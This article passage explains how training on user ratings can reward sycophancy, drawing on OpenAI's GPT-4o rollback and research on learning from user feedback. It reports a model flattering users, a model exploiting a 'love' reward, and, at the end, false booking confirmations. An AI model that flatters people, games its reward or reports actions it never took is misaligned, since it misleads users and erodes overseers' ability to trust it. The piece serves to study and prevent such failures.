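Adding a useful signal, such as users' ratings, can make a flattering reply score higher than an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest reply 1 point above the flattering one, while users' ratings score the flattering reply 2 points higher. If the main signal has 80% of the weight and the ratings have 20%, the honest reply leads by 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points. If the weights are 60% and 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points. These weights are hypothetical because OpenAI did not publish its actual ones.

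It's unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings, because the update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company called its explanation an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, even though staff had been discussing the risk. In an A/B test, a small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive response from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

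The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and how much people used the model. If training on ratings had made the model better at pleasing people, it would probably do well on these measures. The expert testers used a different standard, which is one reason their doubts deserved more weight.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. The rollback to the previous version began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

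OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction and to offer users a choice of personalities. Long-term ratings could help if people tire of flattery or discover that the advice was bad, but they would help less with people who never find out that it was.

OpenAI announced further changes a few days later. It would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality to block a release, even if the A/B tests looked good. It would also give more weight to testers' impressions, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. These measures mostly make it easier to catch a bad model before release, but they don't make a thumbs-up a more accurate measure of quality.

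### What users' replies can teach

Companies still have good reasons to learn from users. Williams and colleagues noted that ratings cost a company nothing, arrive continuously, and can help a model adapt to each person. Follow-up messages can be even more useful, because someone who writes "No, I meant the city in Texas" has identified the mistake and corrected it. Meta had already tried to use such feedback with BlenderBot 3, and code editors can learn from the suggestions that programmers keep.

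This kind of feedback is fairly common. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend reported in 2024 that up to 30% of the chats they examined contained explicit feedback. In 2025, Jin and colleagues, working with Meta, used follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. When a follow-up showed dissatisfaction, they had a model revise the earlier reply to address it, then trained a model on the revision. The trained model followed instructions and adapted to individual users better than the models they compared it with.

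Liu, Zhang and Choi found less consistent benefits the same year. Using what users said in their complaints, and not just the fact that they had complained, improved results on a test with short questions written by people, but not on one with longer and more complex requests from real users. The value of the feedback depended heavily on the quality of the original prompt. If someone makes a vague request and then complains, the complaint may not show what a good answer would have been.

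Han and colleagues at Meta studied ratings instead. They trained a reward model to predict which replies would get a "love" reaction from users, and combined its scores with rewards for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the model trained on these combined rewards received 28% more love reactions. They also reported that the model could exploit the love reward, so they had to balance it carefully against the others. The increase shows that people liked the replies more, as OpenAI's A/B test had seemed to show for GPT-4o.

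Feedback from conversations also misses users who give up without writing a correction, and many satisfied users who leave without commenting. Factual corrections come mainly from people who know enough to notice the error. A person who believes a false answer may thank the assistant for it, and a program that looks for signs of satisfaction would count this as a success.

### Paid labelers or users?

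Users and paid labelers make different mistakes, partly because they know different things:

| | Paid labelers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Know what the request was for | Usually only if they wrote it | Usually |
| Follow the developer's instructions when judging | Yes, for example to reward brevity | No |
| Reveal their views to the model | Only if they hold the conversation themselves | Often |
| See how the advice turns out | Rarely | Sometimes, but often after rating it |

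Williams and colleagues argued that labelers are harder to manipulate than users because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its reply. It can learn what persuades people in general but can't adapt to one person's weaknesses. They noted an important exception in Anthropic's labelers, who talked with the model themselves and so could reveal their opinions in their messages, much as users do.

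People who judge replies in their own conversations are less likely than strangers to misread the request, but they have more reason to reward agreement. The conversation reveals their beliefs to the assistant, and they may enjoy being told that they are right.

Developers could ask each group to judge what it is better placed to know. Users could say whether a reply addressed their request, while labelers with sources and enough time could check whether it was true. But neither group could have detected the false booking confirmations by reading the conversation. A program could have done so by checking whether a booking existed.
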